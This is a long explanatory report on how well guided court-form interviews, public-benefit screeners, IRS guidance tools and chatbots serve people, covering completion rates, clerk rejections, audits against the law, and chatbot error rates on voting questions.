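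Klempner's manual advises testers to check every possible path, which is realistic only for fairly small interviews. It also advises courts to avoid forms with too many branches, or to cover only part of them. New York's interview for tenants sued over unpaid rent ends early for people who receive a rent subsidy, because their defences may differ. This keeps the program manageable but reduces its coverage. The courts have not published the number of tenants it turns away, so the share of the 200,000 cases it could have handled is unknown.

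After release, staff review the surveys and usage figures every quarter. They must update the program when the law, the form or a courthouse's opening hours change, and each change to the text may require a new translation and audio recording. Klempner describes a program as "never finished". In 2012 this work took the equivalent of two full-time lawyers.

### Guide & File in California

California courts offer Guide & File, a system of guided interviews made by Tyler Technologies that covers matters such as divorce, small claims and restraining orders. Unlike New York, the California courts have published how many interviews people started as well as how many they completed. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Guide & File Report* (2022) gives these figures for January 2020 to June 2021. The table shows them for the whole state and for the five counties with the most use.

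| Area | Started | Completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 18,224 | 6,226 | 34.2% |
| Orange | 16,618 | 6,453 | 38.8% |
| Fresno | 9,194 | 3,344 | 36.4% |
| Santa Clara | 8,288 | 3,144 | 37.9% |
| San Diego | 5,238 | 1,962 | 37.5% |
| All of California | 87,020 | 31,198 | 35.9% |

Just over a third of the interviews people started led to a finished document. The rates were similar across the five counties, which suggests that completion depends mostly on the interviews and their users rather than on local conditions.

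Some of the other 64 per cent were not failures. Some people look at an interview out of curiosity or to see what information they will need. Others learn from the opening questions that they need a different form. Some start several times, and each start counts separately. But the 64 per cent also includes people who didn't understand a question, didn't have a document to hand or ran out of patience. The court said it was moving to a new platform because the interviews responded slowly. It did not report how many users fell into each group. If every completed document was correct and useful, 36 per cent is therefore a lower limit on the share of interviews that served their purpose.

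More than 12,000 people answered an optional survey after finishing an interview in 2020. About 85 per cent said the interview was helpful or very helpful, but only 48 per cent found it easy or very easy, and 16 per cent found it difficult or very difficult. People completed about 34 of every 100 interviews they started that year. About 22 of every 100 led to a survey response, including about 18 in which the person said the interview had helped, so opinions of the other 78 or so are unknown.

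Use grew during the pandemic, when courts restricted access to their buildings. Interviews for domestic violence restraining orders rose from 492 in 2019 to 3,175 in 2020. Klempner's manual suggests that these applications may be better left to a clerk or advocate who can explain the dangers. California's courts instead changed the interview so that people could file the request online where a court allowed it. That was reasonable with fewer staff available in person, but the court's report doesn't include how many requests judges granted, which would help show whether the change worked.

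### Whether the court accepts the document

Court clerks check incoming documents and can send them back. A program that asks for every required item should reduce these rejections, and New York's clerks reported that it did. One chief clerk said litigants were producing accurate and complete forms without several trips to her office, and another staff member said the programs had reduced correspondence about missing documents. Klempner's office collected these comments itself, from clerks who liked the programs. Klempner gives no rejection rate for documents from the programs or for handwritten forms.

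The only direct comparison of digital and paper forms comes second-hand from the Filing Fairness Project's toolkit, which cites a 2023 article by Tatiana Grieshofer for the finding that courts returned up to 1 per cent of digital forms because of user errors, against 40 per cent of paper ones. The toolkit doesn't give the number of forms. The digital forms may not have been guided interviews, and people with complicated cases or poor computer skills may have stayed with paper. But if half of the applicants used each version, people's choice of form could explain the whole difference only if 40 of every 41 people who were going to make a mistake chose paper, which is hard to believe. A program can also prevent some mistakes, for example by not letting the user continue until they fill in a required answer. So digital forms probably do reduce errors, though the effect may be much smaller than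 the difference between these percentages.

Illinois has required people to file civil cases electronically since 2018. *Improving the E-Filing Experience for Self-Represented Litigants in Illinois* (Chavan, 2022) describes why clerks there reject filings. It draws on interviews with five navigators (who help people without lawyers use the courts), focus groups with 24 clerks and court staff, and comments from a survey of filers. Clerks rejected filings because people had chosen the wrong filing code, which identifies the type of document. They also rejected photographs, several documents combined in one file, and forms with the instructions still attached.

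One navigator estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of people had the wrong filing code. This is an impression based on people who came for help, some because a clerk had already rejected their filing, so it isn't a rejection rate for Illinois. Clerks rejected one woman's filing three times, and a fourth time after a navigator had helped her over Zoom. She had paid nearly $1,000 by then, because the fee was $334 for each attempt and refunds took two weeks.

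Most of these rejections concern the step after the form, so a guided interview could fill in every line of her form correctly without preventing them. In California, Guide & File can send a finished document straight to courts that use the same company's case management system. Elsewhere, the user has to print it and take it to the courthouse, or save it and upload it through another service. Los Angeles Superior Court reported that the number of documents filed electronically through Guide & File rose by 225 per cent between 2019 and 2020, but not the share that clerks accepted. A court that already records each rejection and its reason could easily calculate that share.

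The programs' success also depends on the staff who receive the documents. Klempner warned that a clerk might reject a good document because its format was unfamiliar. New York's courts first trained supervisors and relied on them to instruct their offices. That didn't work, so the courts began demonstrating the programs to all staff. During testing, court staff sometimes disagreed about what they would accept. In a state without uniform forms, the same document could be acceptable in one county but not in the next.

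Like New York's survey, the Illinois survey reached only people who had managed to file, yet 57 per cent of them said the process was difficult or very difficult. Successful users can therefore still give poor ratings to a system that is hard to use. New York's 98 per cent is probably too high as an estimate for everyone who started, but it is unlikely to be due only to who answered.

### Whether people get the legal result

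Klempner's manual claims that people who use court-built programs have a better chance of winning, but gives no figures. The effect is hard to measure because a judge may refuse a well-prepared request for good reasons, and a tenant with no defence will usually lose whichever form she uses. The most useful measure depends on the type of case.

Bankruptcy has an unusually clear result, because a court either discharges a person's debts, meaning that they no longer have to pay them, or does not. Upsolve, an American non-profit, offers a free guided interview for people who want to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the simplest kind for individuals. Its discharge rate could be calculated among people who filed, which measures how well the documents held up in court, or among everyone who started the interview, which also counts people who gave up or whose cases were too complicated for the program.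 A tool that accepts only simple cases should have a high discharge rate among filers, so comparing that rate with the rate for all people without lawyers would make the tool seem more effective than it is. A fairer comparison would use people with similar debts, income and property who prepared their own papers.

For other tools, a good result may leave no record in court. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and condominium disputes online, offers a free guided interview called the Solution Explorer. It asks people about their dispute, gives them legal information and tools such as template letters, and directs them to an application form if they still need one. People who send a letter and get paid have no reason to apply, but people who give up because the questions confuse them don't apply either, and the tribunal cannot tell these two groups apart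 from its usage figures alone. To find out how well the tool works, the tribunal would need to contact a sample of users some months later, including those who left before the end.

### Replacing a web form with an interview

Community Legal Aid in Massachusetts is one of the few organisations to have published figures from before and after it introduced a guided interview. People used the interview to ask the organisation for legal help, so "accepted" here means that its staff opened a case, not that a court took a document.

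Until July 2017, people applied to Community Legal Aid through an ordinary web form. Anyone in the world could submit it, whatever their legal problem, and many applicants ignored the website's explanation of whom the organisation served. Staff accepted 35 per cent of the applications. After the organisation replaced the form, it received 1,545 applications by 1 April 2018 and accepted about 820 of them (53 per cent), according to its *TIG Final Evaluation Report* (2018).

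The interview stops people who live outside the organisation's area or have a type of problem that it doesn't handle. They never submit an application, so they are missing from the 1,545. That alone could account for the whole increase. Suppose 100 people seek help and staff would accept 35 of them under either system. If the interview turns away 34 of the others, staff receive 66 applications and still accept 35, so the acceptance rate rises to 53 per cent without any more people getting help.

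The change may still have been worthwhile. With the web form, staff rejected nearly two applications for each one they accepted, and with the interview they rejected fewer than one. People who had no chance of acceptance found out immediately and received links to other services. But the comparison is between two periods, and the mix of applicants may have changed for other reasons.

A fuller evaluation would also report how many people the interview turned away and what share of them were eligible. To limit wrongful rejections, the organisation had staff review applicants' answers about their finances and did not let the program reject anyone on that basis. It expected mistakes in those answers, and some of its grants had no income limit. Everyone the program rejected was also told they could apply again by phone if they thought the rejection was a mistake.

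People who live elsewhere but face a divorce case within the area were harder to reach. They might be eligible, but the interview explained this in a "Learn More" box that users had to open. Klempner's manual advises against putting essential information there because most litigants don't read it. Community Legal Aid's figures support that advice. Between 12 February and 2 April 2018, people used the English interview 516 times and opened "Learn More" boxes 64 times, so at most about 12 per cent of uses involved opening one.

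Of 239 applicants who finished the interview and answered a survey in March and April 2018, 224 said that applying was easy and 3 said that it was hard. The organisation put the survey between the submit button and the final confirmation page, which made it look compulsory and probably brought in people who would otherwise have skipped it. This addresses one weakness of New York's survey, but the results still leave out people who were rejected by the interview or gave up.

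### The Ontario study

Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), a legal education organisation, offers guided interviews for Ontario family court forms, called Guided Pathways. *Court Form Accessibility* (Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study, examined the pathway for Form 8, which people use to ask a family court for a divorce, child support, time with their children or a share of property. It combined the records of real users with close observation of a few volunteers.

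The researchers judged forms by functional literacy, meaning how well people can use written information to complete a task. A question can be hard to answer even when its words are easy. Most people know what "address" means, but they may have trouble if the form doesn't specify whose address to enter. Difficulty also depends on what a person has to do to find the answer. Giving a landlord's address only requires looking up a fact. It is harder to move back and forth between a form and its guide, or to compare several figures in a table to work out whether one qualifies for a benefit. Explaining how one arrived at a claim for reduced rent is harder still, because the person has to compose the answer. CLEO used this method in 2019 to revise three of its pathways, including the one for Form 8, before the researchers collected their data.

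Between September 2019 and June 2020, the system recorded 1,162 users, of whom 927 (79.8 per cent) finished the form. Of those who finished, 607 did so in one session and 320 needed more. When these 320 people first stopped, 284 (88.8 per cent) were in the section about their legal claims. Of the 235 people who never finished, 102 had come back at least once, and 52 of those had also left in that section. Earlier sections ask mainly for basic facts such as names and dates, while the claims section asks, for example, how much support a person wants and why.

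The completion rate is more than double California's, but the two can't be compared directly because Ontario's system recorded only people who left through its formal exit, not those who closed the browser or turned off the computer. The researchers acknowledged that the missing group could include people who were having the greatest difficulty, as well as people who were browsing, had a technical problem or learned from the screening questions that the pathway wasn't suitable for them.

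Ontario's completion rate would be 73 per cent if only 100 people closed their browsers without finishing, but it would fall to California's 36 per cent if about 1,400 did. The data are also biased towards a lower rate, because the researchers analysed only each person's first version of Form 8. About 36 per cent of the recorded users started the form more than once, and anyone who abandoned a first attempt and completed a second would count as not finishing.

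The pathway ended with three optional survey questions, and 227 people answered at least one. When the researchers asked what was most difficult, the most common answer was "none" or "nothing". But some people had trouble remembering dates, and others did not know what or how much to write in the open text boxes. One person mentioned the emotional toll of the process. As in New York and California, people who had given up earlier did not see these questions.

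### Watching people fill in Form 8

To see the difficulties directly, Salyzyn and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates with no legal training. Each received one of four invented family situations and completed either the pathway or the ordinary PDF version of Form 8 while thinking aloud. The table lists the main differences.

| Part of the form | With the PDF | In the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties | Some participants hesitated over "applicant" and "respondent", though all chose correctly in the end | Asks for "your information" and "your partner's information" |
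| Address | One wondered whether "address for service" meant a workplace, and another whether to give a current or former home | Asks for a mailing address and explains that the court will send mail there |
| Section that a clerk normally fills in | Participants tried to complete it themselves | Does not show it |
| List of possible claims | Several were confused by columns for different laws and courts | Shows a single list that fits the user's situation, with definitions |
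| Details of a claim | Participants wrote little or left the box blank | Asks a series of smaller questions, 12 of them for child support |

Some of the improvements, such as hiding irrelevant sections, depend on software. Others come from better wording, such as asking for "your information" instead of the applicant's, and a court could make them on a paper form. An evaluation that compares a new interview with an old, badly written form therefore measures the combined effect of the software and the editing. To separate the two, a court would also need to test a rewritten paper form.

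Participants did not notice their most worrying mistake. Three students using the PDF ticked "costs" as a claim because they thought it meant moving expenses or general financial support, when it means the legal costs of the case. They didn't say they were confused, and might well have said in a survey that the question was clear.

Some students using the pathway still had trouble understanding the possible claims. After reading the definition of prejudgement interest, which is interest on money owed for the period before the court's decision, one student said, "honestly I still don't know what a prejudgement interest is". Others struggled with claims about family arbitration and "exclusive possession of matrimonial home", the right to live in the family home without the other spouse. Replacing a technical term with an everyday one doesn't always help, because the person needs to know its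 legal consequences.

Free-text answers were the other lasting problem. The smaller questions led people to give more detail, and many students opened the instructions on how to answer, but one did not know whether they were writing too little or too much, and another wasn't sure the answer was legally correct. A program with fixed questions can prompt for facts that usually matter, but it cannot detect when a reply leaves out an important one. This is why Salyzyn and colleagues mention growing interest in using language models to help people tell their story.

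New York's designers reached a similar conclusion from experience. Klempner's manual recommends avoiding free text wherever possible and offering a list of common answers, with a space for anything else. This works well for an excuse such as not receiving the court papers, but less well for a parent describing years of caring for a child, because a list can't include the personal details that make the case persuasive.

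The study gives good evidence about where people get confused, but weaker evidence about how often. Its 19 participants were too few for precise rates, and all were students fluent in English with nothing at stake. Their education was less unusual than it may seem, since about two-thirds of Canadians who represent themselves have a degree or college diploma, but real litigants are often under severe stress. The researchers decided against observing people with active cases because they would have had to watch someone make a mistake that could damage their case without being able to help.

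Being observed may also have made the students more careful. Those using the pathway opened definitions repeatedly, while people applying to Community Legal Aid rarely opened explanations. The comparison is rough because the Massachusetts interview is much shorter and has fewer legal terms. But some of the benefit the researchers saw depends on people reading the definitions, and Ontario's system did not record whether real users opened them.

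### The missing controlled comparison

None of the evaluations in New York, California, Massachusetts or Ontario randomly assigned real litigants to use either a guided interview or the form it replaced. The Ontario researchers report that they randomly assigned the invented situations, but do not say whether they also randomly assigned the two formats. New York and California published no data from a comparison group. Community Legal Aid compared different people in two periods.

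Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose whether to use the interview or the paper form. Someone who finds a court's website, has a computer and feels able to complete an interview is probably more likely to succeed with a paper form too. A court that compared interview users with paper users would mistake the effect of those advantages for an effect of the program.

A court could test guided interviews fairly without denying anyone help. New York's survey suggests that most users learn about the interviews from court staff, so clerks could recommend the interview on randomly chosen days and the paper form on the others, while leaving both available to everyone. The court would record whether each person filed, whether the clerk accepted the document and what the judge decided.

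Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose that clerks accept 60 per cent of paper forms and the court hopes the interview will raise this to 70 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial with about 350 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the clerk's recommendation changed the choice of only half the people, the difference would shrink to five percentage points, and the court would need about four times as many people. A busy courthouse could still manage that within a year. The analysis would have to include everyone who came to the counter for a form, even those who never filed, because the existing figures leave them out.

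## Errors found when rule-based tools are audited against the law

Completion rates can't reveal a wrong rule, because people who get a wrong answer still finish. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare the program's results with the law. Escher and Banovic (2020) did this in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* for "Do I Qualify?", a screening tool on Pennsylvania's public benefits website. Users enter their household members and earnings, and the tool predicts whether they qualify for health coverage, food assistance, cash assistance, free or cheaper school meals, and help paying for child care.

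The prediction is unofficial, and anyone can still apply. But the website's homepage shows "Do I Qualify?" beside "Apply Now", with the same icons and colours, so a family that gets a discouraging result may never apply.

### How the Pennsylvania audit worked

Escher and Banovic asked the state for the tool's code but did not get it. They tested the tool from the outside, in four steps:

1. **Build realistic households.** They started with 2017 census survey records for Pennsylvania, which contain most of the facts the tool asks for. They estimated the rest, such as savings and medical bills, from other surveys.
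2. **Enter them automatically.** In September 2019, a script filled in each page, clicked "Next" and saved the results for 68,983 households. It ran up to ten sessions at once and paused if the website slowed down.
3. **Encode the law independently.** A researcher with degrees in law and computer science read the statutes and policy manuals, which run to hundreds of pages, and wrote a separate program for each benefit's rules.
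4. **Compare the two sets of results.** They counted eligible households that the tool rejected separately from ineligible ones that it accepted, because the two mistakes do different harm.

Escher and Banovic wanted to estimate how many people an error would affect, so they chose households that resembled the state's population instead of trying to cover every branch of the program. The method can therefore miss an error that affects only very unusual families.

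### Results for each benefit

The table compares the tool's results with those of the independent program. Percentages are shares of all 68,983 households.

| Benefit | Eligible according to the tool | Eligible according to the independent program | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 (4.6% to 6.7%) | Rejected every household |
| School meals | 4,230 (6.1%) | 3,310 (4.8%) | Accepted some families with very high incomes |
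| Food assistance | 21,071 (30.5%) | 21,568 to 26,945 (31.3% to 39.1%) | Counted schoolchildren's earnings |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 (3.3%) | No count | Rejected grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 (99.4%) | No count | Sent people over 65 to the wrong program |

Pennsylvania helps with child care if a family has an income below 200 per cent of the federal poverty guideline, a child young enough to need supervision, and no parent free to provide it. The lower figure of 3,198 includes only families in which every parent has a job or a disability. The higher figure adds families with an unemployed parent, who may qualify if that parent has a job lined up. The tool rejected all of them. To make sure their script hadn't caused the rejections, the researchers entered ten of the families by hand and got the same result.

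In the child care results, the error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. On the stricter reading, the tool gave a wrong answer to 4.6 per cent of all households, so a state report could have called it 95 per cent accurate. But it was wrong for every family entitled to the benefit, and a tool that told all households they were ineligible would have been just as accurate.

Most of the school meals tool's errors were acceptances of ineligible households. It accepted 939 households that the independent program rejected, and 334 of these had six-figure incomes. One family of five had an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815. The tool missed only 19 of the 3,310 eligible households, but the households it rejected included 16 with foster children. Foster children qualify whatever the household earns, but the tool never asks about them, so these families could not have got the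 right result by answering more carefully.

For food assistance, the tool rejected at least 497 eligible households. The range in the table is wide because people with higher incomes can still qualify after deducting expenses such as medical bills, and the tool doesn't ask about many of these expenses.

The researchers traced some of the food assistance errors to one rule. The state's manual excludes the earnings of a child aged 17 or younger who goes to school and lives with a parent. One test family had two parents who earned $39,000 together and a 16-year-old son who earned $5,000. The limit for a family of four was $41,200, so the family qualified on the parents' income, but the tool rejected it. When a researcher changed only the son's income, to zero, the tool accepted the family.

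Escher and Banovic published no independent count of eligible households for the other two benefits, so nobody can calculate an error rate for either from their figures. They did find that the tool wrongly rejected grandparents who were raising grandchildren and had incomes above the limit. These grandparents can still receive cash assistance for the children. The tool also directed people over 65 to the Health Insurance Marketplace, although their usual program is Medicare, which isn't part of the Marketplace.

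The cash assistance manual was out of date too. It still described General Assistance, a program for very poor people with disabilities, which the state legislature had ended on 1 August 2019. The researchers checked the new law and left the program out. An auditor who relied on the manual alone would have encoded the repealed rule and marked the tool wrong for not applying it.

The same method can also identify unnecessary questions. For cash assistance, the state's "Do I Qualify?" tool asked whether female household members between certain ages had undergone an operation that prevents pregnancy. The researchers found no such requirement in the cash assistance manual. They took 9,074 households for which they had answered yes to this intrusive question, changed the answer to no, and got the same results for every benefit.

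### Why users could not notice the errors

A parent who was wrongly rejected for child care aid had little reason to suspect a mistake. To challenge the result, she would have needed to know the eligibility rules, which she was using the tool to find out. A "More Information" link below the result opened 368 words of small print, which gave nine additional ways to qualify, five common reasons for not qualifying and a telephone number, but didn't mention that the tool rejected everyone.

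She also had no official decision to appeal. A full application leaves a record that a lawyer can examine, but a screening result doesn't, and some screening tools erase users' answers afterwards. Even a parent who suspected a mistake had only her own case, so she couldn't tell whether the tool had misread one unusual fact about her family or was rejecting everybody.

Outsiders could find the errors partly because the rule-based tool always gave the same result for the same facts. The researchers could change one fact, such as the son's earnings, and attribute any change in the result to it. They could also enter invented facts, because the tool didn't require users to certify that their information was true. They could not have tested the full application this way, because filing false applications is fraud.

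Benefits law also gave them definite answers to compare the results with, because most eligibility requirements are bright-line rules, which have only one correct answer once the facts are known. A family of four's income is either below the limit or not, so two people who encode the rule properly will get the same result.

The independent program could also contain mistakes, so someone has to check each disagreement against the legal text. There is little doubt about which program was wrong in the cases of the rejected child care families and the $828,500 family, but closer cases would need a second lawyer.

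The audit also didn't cover mistakes users make when entering their information. For food assistance, a household means people who buy and prepare meals together, so a woman who cooks separately from her roommate should leave him out. "Do I Qualify?" asks for the household members without explaining this, and many people would probably list him. The script entered every household as a group that ate together, so the audit couldn't measure how often real users make this mistake.

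It is also not known how many families gave up after the screener wrongly rejected them. Some may have ignored the result and applied anyway. Escher and Banovic thought this needed more study, and a state could study it by asking new applicants whether they used the screener and what it predicted.

### The Interactive Tax Assistant

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers the public a guided interview called the Interactive Tax Assistant. It grew out of the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, which the agency created for its staff in 2008 because employees who looked up answers in printed publications were giving callers inconsistent and sometimes conflicting advice. Employees read the tool's questions to the caller, enter the replies and read out the answer. The public version followed in 2010.

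By January 2021, the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant covered 55 topics, such as whether a person has to file a return or can deduct medical expenses. It receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year, according to *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study of federal guidance tools. Blank and Osofsky, both law professors, compared the tool's answers with the statutes, regulations and court decisions, and interviewed officials at the agencies that run such tools.

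One audit found that a tax guidance tool often answers simple questions correctly. For example, a single mother who asked about her filing deadline in early April 2020 would have learned, after a few questions, that the government had moved it to 15 July because of the pandemic. The tool made mistakes when the law was even slightly more complicated.

In one example, a car salesman wants to deduct the cost of an MBA, which he hopes will help him become a manager. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or business. He answers no, because the dealership doesn't formally require its managers to have one. After a few more questions, the tool tells him that the expense is deductible. But the law on this is unsettled, as the IRS has often challenged such deductions and the courts have decided some cases for the taxpayer and others for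 the government.

In another example, the error works against the taxpayer. A swimmer has a university scholarship that requires her to compete and attend fundraising events. Her parents ask whether it is taxable, and the tool asks how much of it was payment for services. They answer "all", and the tool states that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, however, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university won't cancel it when the student can't take part, for example because of an injury. The tool never asks about cancellation, so the parents might pay tax they don't owe.

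The scholarship case could be classed as either an encoding error or an input error. The tool processed the parents' answer correctly, and their answer was reasonable in ordinary English. But the law gives "services" a narrower meaning than they did, and the interview's developers knew, or could have known, about the ruling. A question about what happens if the student is injured would have avoided the problem.

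The business degree error is harder to fix, because courts look closely at each person's circumstances. The tool could still explain that the answer is uncertain and list the facts that matter. The method used in Pennsylvania would not find this kind of error, because an auditor could not write an independent program that gives the right answer. A lawyer would have to read the tool's questions and notice what they leave out.

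Blank and Osofsky call this pattern "simplexity" and return to it in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), a chapter of their book. Officials told them that the short answers were deliberate. One agency had learned from user tests that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and had moved the details behind a link. That is reasonable, since a long answer that nobody reads doesn't help. But the agencies mostly evaluated whether people found the tools easy to use, and paid little attention to how far the answers departed from the law.

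Blank and Osofsky looked for answers that departed from the law and did not draw a random sample, so their examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

People who rely on a wrong answer have little protection. The tool's answers don't bind the IRS, and if it imposes a penalty for negligence, the tool is not among the authorities the taxpayer can cite to show a reasonable basis for the deduction. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025), an essay on Blank and Osofsky's book, agrees that people misled by such informal guidance have limited ability to get legal relief.

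The tools are also harder to audit than they could be, because none of the federal agencies publishes an archive of changes to its tools' questions and answers. If the IRS questions a deduction two years later, the salesman may be unable to find out what the tool asked when he used it. He can print the interview and its result when he finishes, but he has to think to do this before he knows there is a problem.

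### The same problem in a scripted chatbot

The US immigration agency's chatbot, Emma, lets people type questions in their own words, but staff approve all the answers in advance. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months. It replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status.

That is correct but incomplete, because an absence of more than six months can interrupt the five years of continuous residence that most people need to become citizens. Someone who left to care for a sick relative might learn this only when she applied for citizenship. A lawyer would probably have asked about her plans. Emma's warning was on a web page that the user could reach only through another link.

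The agency reported in 2020 that Emma had a "success rate" of 93 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Spanish, and linked the improvement to fewer "I don't know" replies. If the measure mainly counts whether the chatbot found an answer, the eight-month reply would count as a success. The IRS introduced automated chatbots in December 2021. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined them along with other chat services. According to FedScoop, a trade publication, the inspectors found that the IRS had no reliable measures of how people used its chat services.

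### What tax inspectors found

The inspectors have also tested the answers IRS staff give with the help of the guided tool. For TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Provides Helpful and Accurate Tax Law Assistance* (2011), auditors posed as taxpayers and asked 35 questions at walk-in centres and 15 by telephone. All 50 answers were correct, compared with 50 of 53 in a similar 2007 audit. Telephone staff used the required aids to make sure they had collected the relevant facts.

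The auditors got fifty correct answers by repeating five questions, so the result covers only five points of tax law. Fifty different questions answered correctly would normally have put the upper limit on the error rate at about 6 per cent. The public tool did not offer two of the five topics. The report describes the tool's answers as accurate but does not count them separately.

TIGTA's *New Web-based Tool Gets Good Reviews From IRS Taxpayer Assistors* (2011) reports a survey in which 81 per cent of the 610 employees who responded said that the tool helped them give accurate answers. Employees are better placed than the public to notice a wrong answer, but they too might trust one that sounded right.

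The latest audit had a much worse result. For TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), auditors made 91 unannounced visits to walk-in centres in 2025 and got full assistance on 61 of them. On 28 of those 61 visits (46 per cent), the answer was wrong. The auditors asked one of three questions on each visit:

| Question | Wrong answers |
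|---|---|
| Can I get my share of a joint refund if my spouse owes old taxes? | 20 |
| Do I owe tax on a home I bought last year and sold to move for work? | 4 |
| Can I claim a credit for my dependent's college tuition? | 4 |

The IRS requires staff to use the guided tool for such questions and can discipline those who don't, but the auditors saw some employees answer without it. Managers said some staff had tried to answer technical questions beyond their training, and others had not managed to switch from account problems to tax law.

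The 46 per cent error rate doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, because the auditors treated the tool's answers as correct. If they had asked about business degrees, they would have marked an employee wrong for warning the car salesman that courts had disagreed about them. The audit also doesn't report how many of the 28 wrong answers came from staff who had skipped the tool. The auditors chose centres near their own staff, so the rate can't be generalised to all centres.

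The results give some support to the tool's original purpose. Staff who answer the public's common questions from memory can get them wrong, and a fixed set of questions should make their answers more consistent. None of these audits compared the staff and the tool fairly, which would require inspectors to grade both against answers written by tax lawyers who had not looked at the tool.

### When the program makes the decision

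Some rule-based systems decide cases instead of giving advice, and their mistakes harm people directly. IBM automated Indiana's welfare system, which then wrongly rejected thousands of applicants, some of whom died while their appeals were pending, according to the sources Escher and Banovic cite. The state kept the system for three years. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, made more than 34,000 false findings of fraud and took money from people who were out of work. The state agency took two years to correct the problem.

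Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a program can follow its instructions correctly and still break the law. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, but benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. If someone earned nothing during six months on benefits and then A$1,500 a fortnight in a new job for the rest of the year, averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$750 a fortnight while claiming. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

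These cases are relevant because the errors arise in much the same way as errors in guided interviews, and because official decisions leave records that screening results don't. A person who receives a demand for money has a document to show a lawyer and a decision to appeal. The cases are not evidence of the error rate of guided interviews, which leave the final decision to a judge or an official.

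In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas studied 71 American court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Gules-Guctas found that outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of the system compromised the translation of statutes into program logic. Gules-Guctas treats the errors as a problem of governance as well as technology, and recommends combined legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after each failure.

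Errors in the advice tools have similar causes. Leaving foster children out of the Pennsylvania screener was a design choice, and yes-or-no answers can't settle the business degree question. Court dockets can't show how often such errors happen, because they include only those that people discovered and had the means to contest. Someone who closes a screening tool after a wrong rejection will probably never appear in one.

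### How one error spreads, and how one correction stops it

A wrong rule gives the same wrong result to everyone whose answers lead to it. If 1,000 eligible families had used the Pennsylvania screener to check for child care aid, all of them would have received the wrong answer. Caseworkers with a 5 per cent error rate would have misinformed about 50 of them, and some of those 50 might have got the right answer by asking someone else. Using a rule-based tool again with the same answers gives the same result. One wrong rule can affect many people, since the Interactive Tax Assistant gets 2.5 million visits a year, an average of about 45,000 for each of its 55 topics.

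The same consistency makes the error easier to correct. If the IRS added a question about cancellation to the scholarship interview, every later user would see it. Mistakes by employees at more than 350 centres are harder to correct. After the 2026 audit, the IRS agreed to provide annual refresher training and to emphasise that employees who ignored the tool could be disciplined. It had already added a reminder to the software that staff use for appointments. These steps might reduce employees' mistakes but can't eliminate them. A chatbot falls between the interview and the employees, because it may give one person the wrong answer and the next person the right one.

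The correction doesn't reach people who have already used the tool. A deployer can contact them only if it has kept records, which may contain sensitive information about poor families. One compromise is to let users leave an email address and store it with their result and the version of the rules used, but not with their answers.

The harm an error does therefore depends largely on how long it lasts. Blank and Osofsky couldn't always establish who was responsible for tracking changes in the law, and one official admitted that guidance was harder to keep current when something other than a new statute made it outdated. Escher and Banovic suggest repeating their audit regularly, especially after the federal government publishes its annual poverty guidelines. The households and script can be reused as long as the website's layout stays the same, so most of the work is checking whether the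 legal rules have changed.

Designers can also limit the harm from errors they haven't found yet. Escher and Banovic argue that when a tool lacks the facts to decide, it should predict that the person is eligible. An unnecessary application takes a family's time, and a refusal after a long form can be distressing, but a wrong rejection can leave the family without food, housing or medical care. They also suggest that a state without enough money to keep a screener accurate might do better to spend what it has on something else. If wrong rejections do stop people from applying, a parent in Pennsylvania who needed child care would have been better off skipping the screener and clicking "Apply Now".

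## How accurately language models answer legal questions

Researchers can audit a chatbot much as Escher and Banovic audited the Pennsylvania screener, by sending it a set of questions and grading the replies against the law. They can't trace a wrong reply to a particular rule, however, so they report an error rate for a sample of questions. Because no members of the public take part, these tests measure the quality of the answers but not what people would do with them.

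### Seven chatbots on voting rules

Voting rules, like court procedure, are hard for chatbots because they consist largely of deadlines and required steps, differ between states, and change often. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them, word for word, about the candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

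In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step, so at most about four in ten of the wrong answers were that serious.

One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The average for the other four products was about 7 per cent, if all seven gave the same number of answers. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations with Claude on its website and apps on Election Day were about elections or voting.

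A chatbot's website can give different answers from its developer interface, the connection through which other companies' software sends questions to the model. Researchers who ran a similar test in 2024 through developer interfaces acknowledged this in the Las Vegas Sun. Results from the website are the most relevant to voters who use it. But a court that builds its own chatbot will usually connect through the developer interface and may not get the consumer product's safeguards, so a published error rate for that product may not apply to the court's chatbot.

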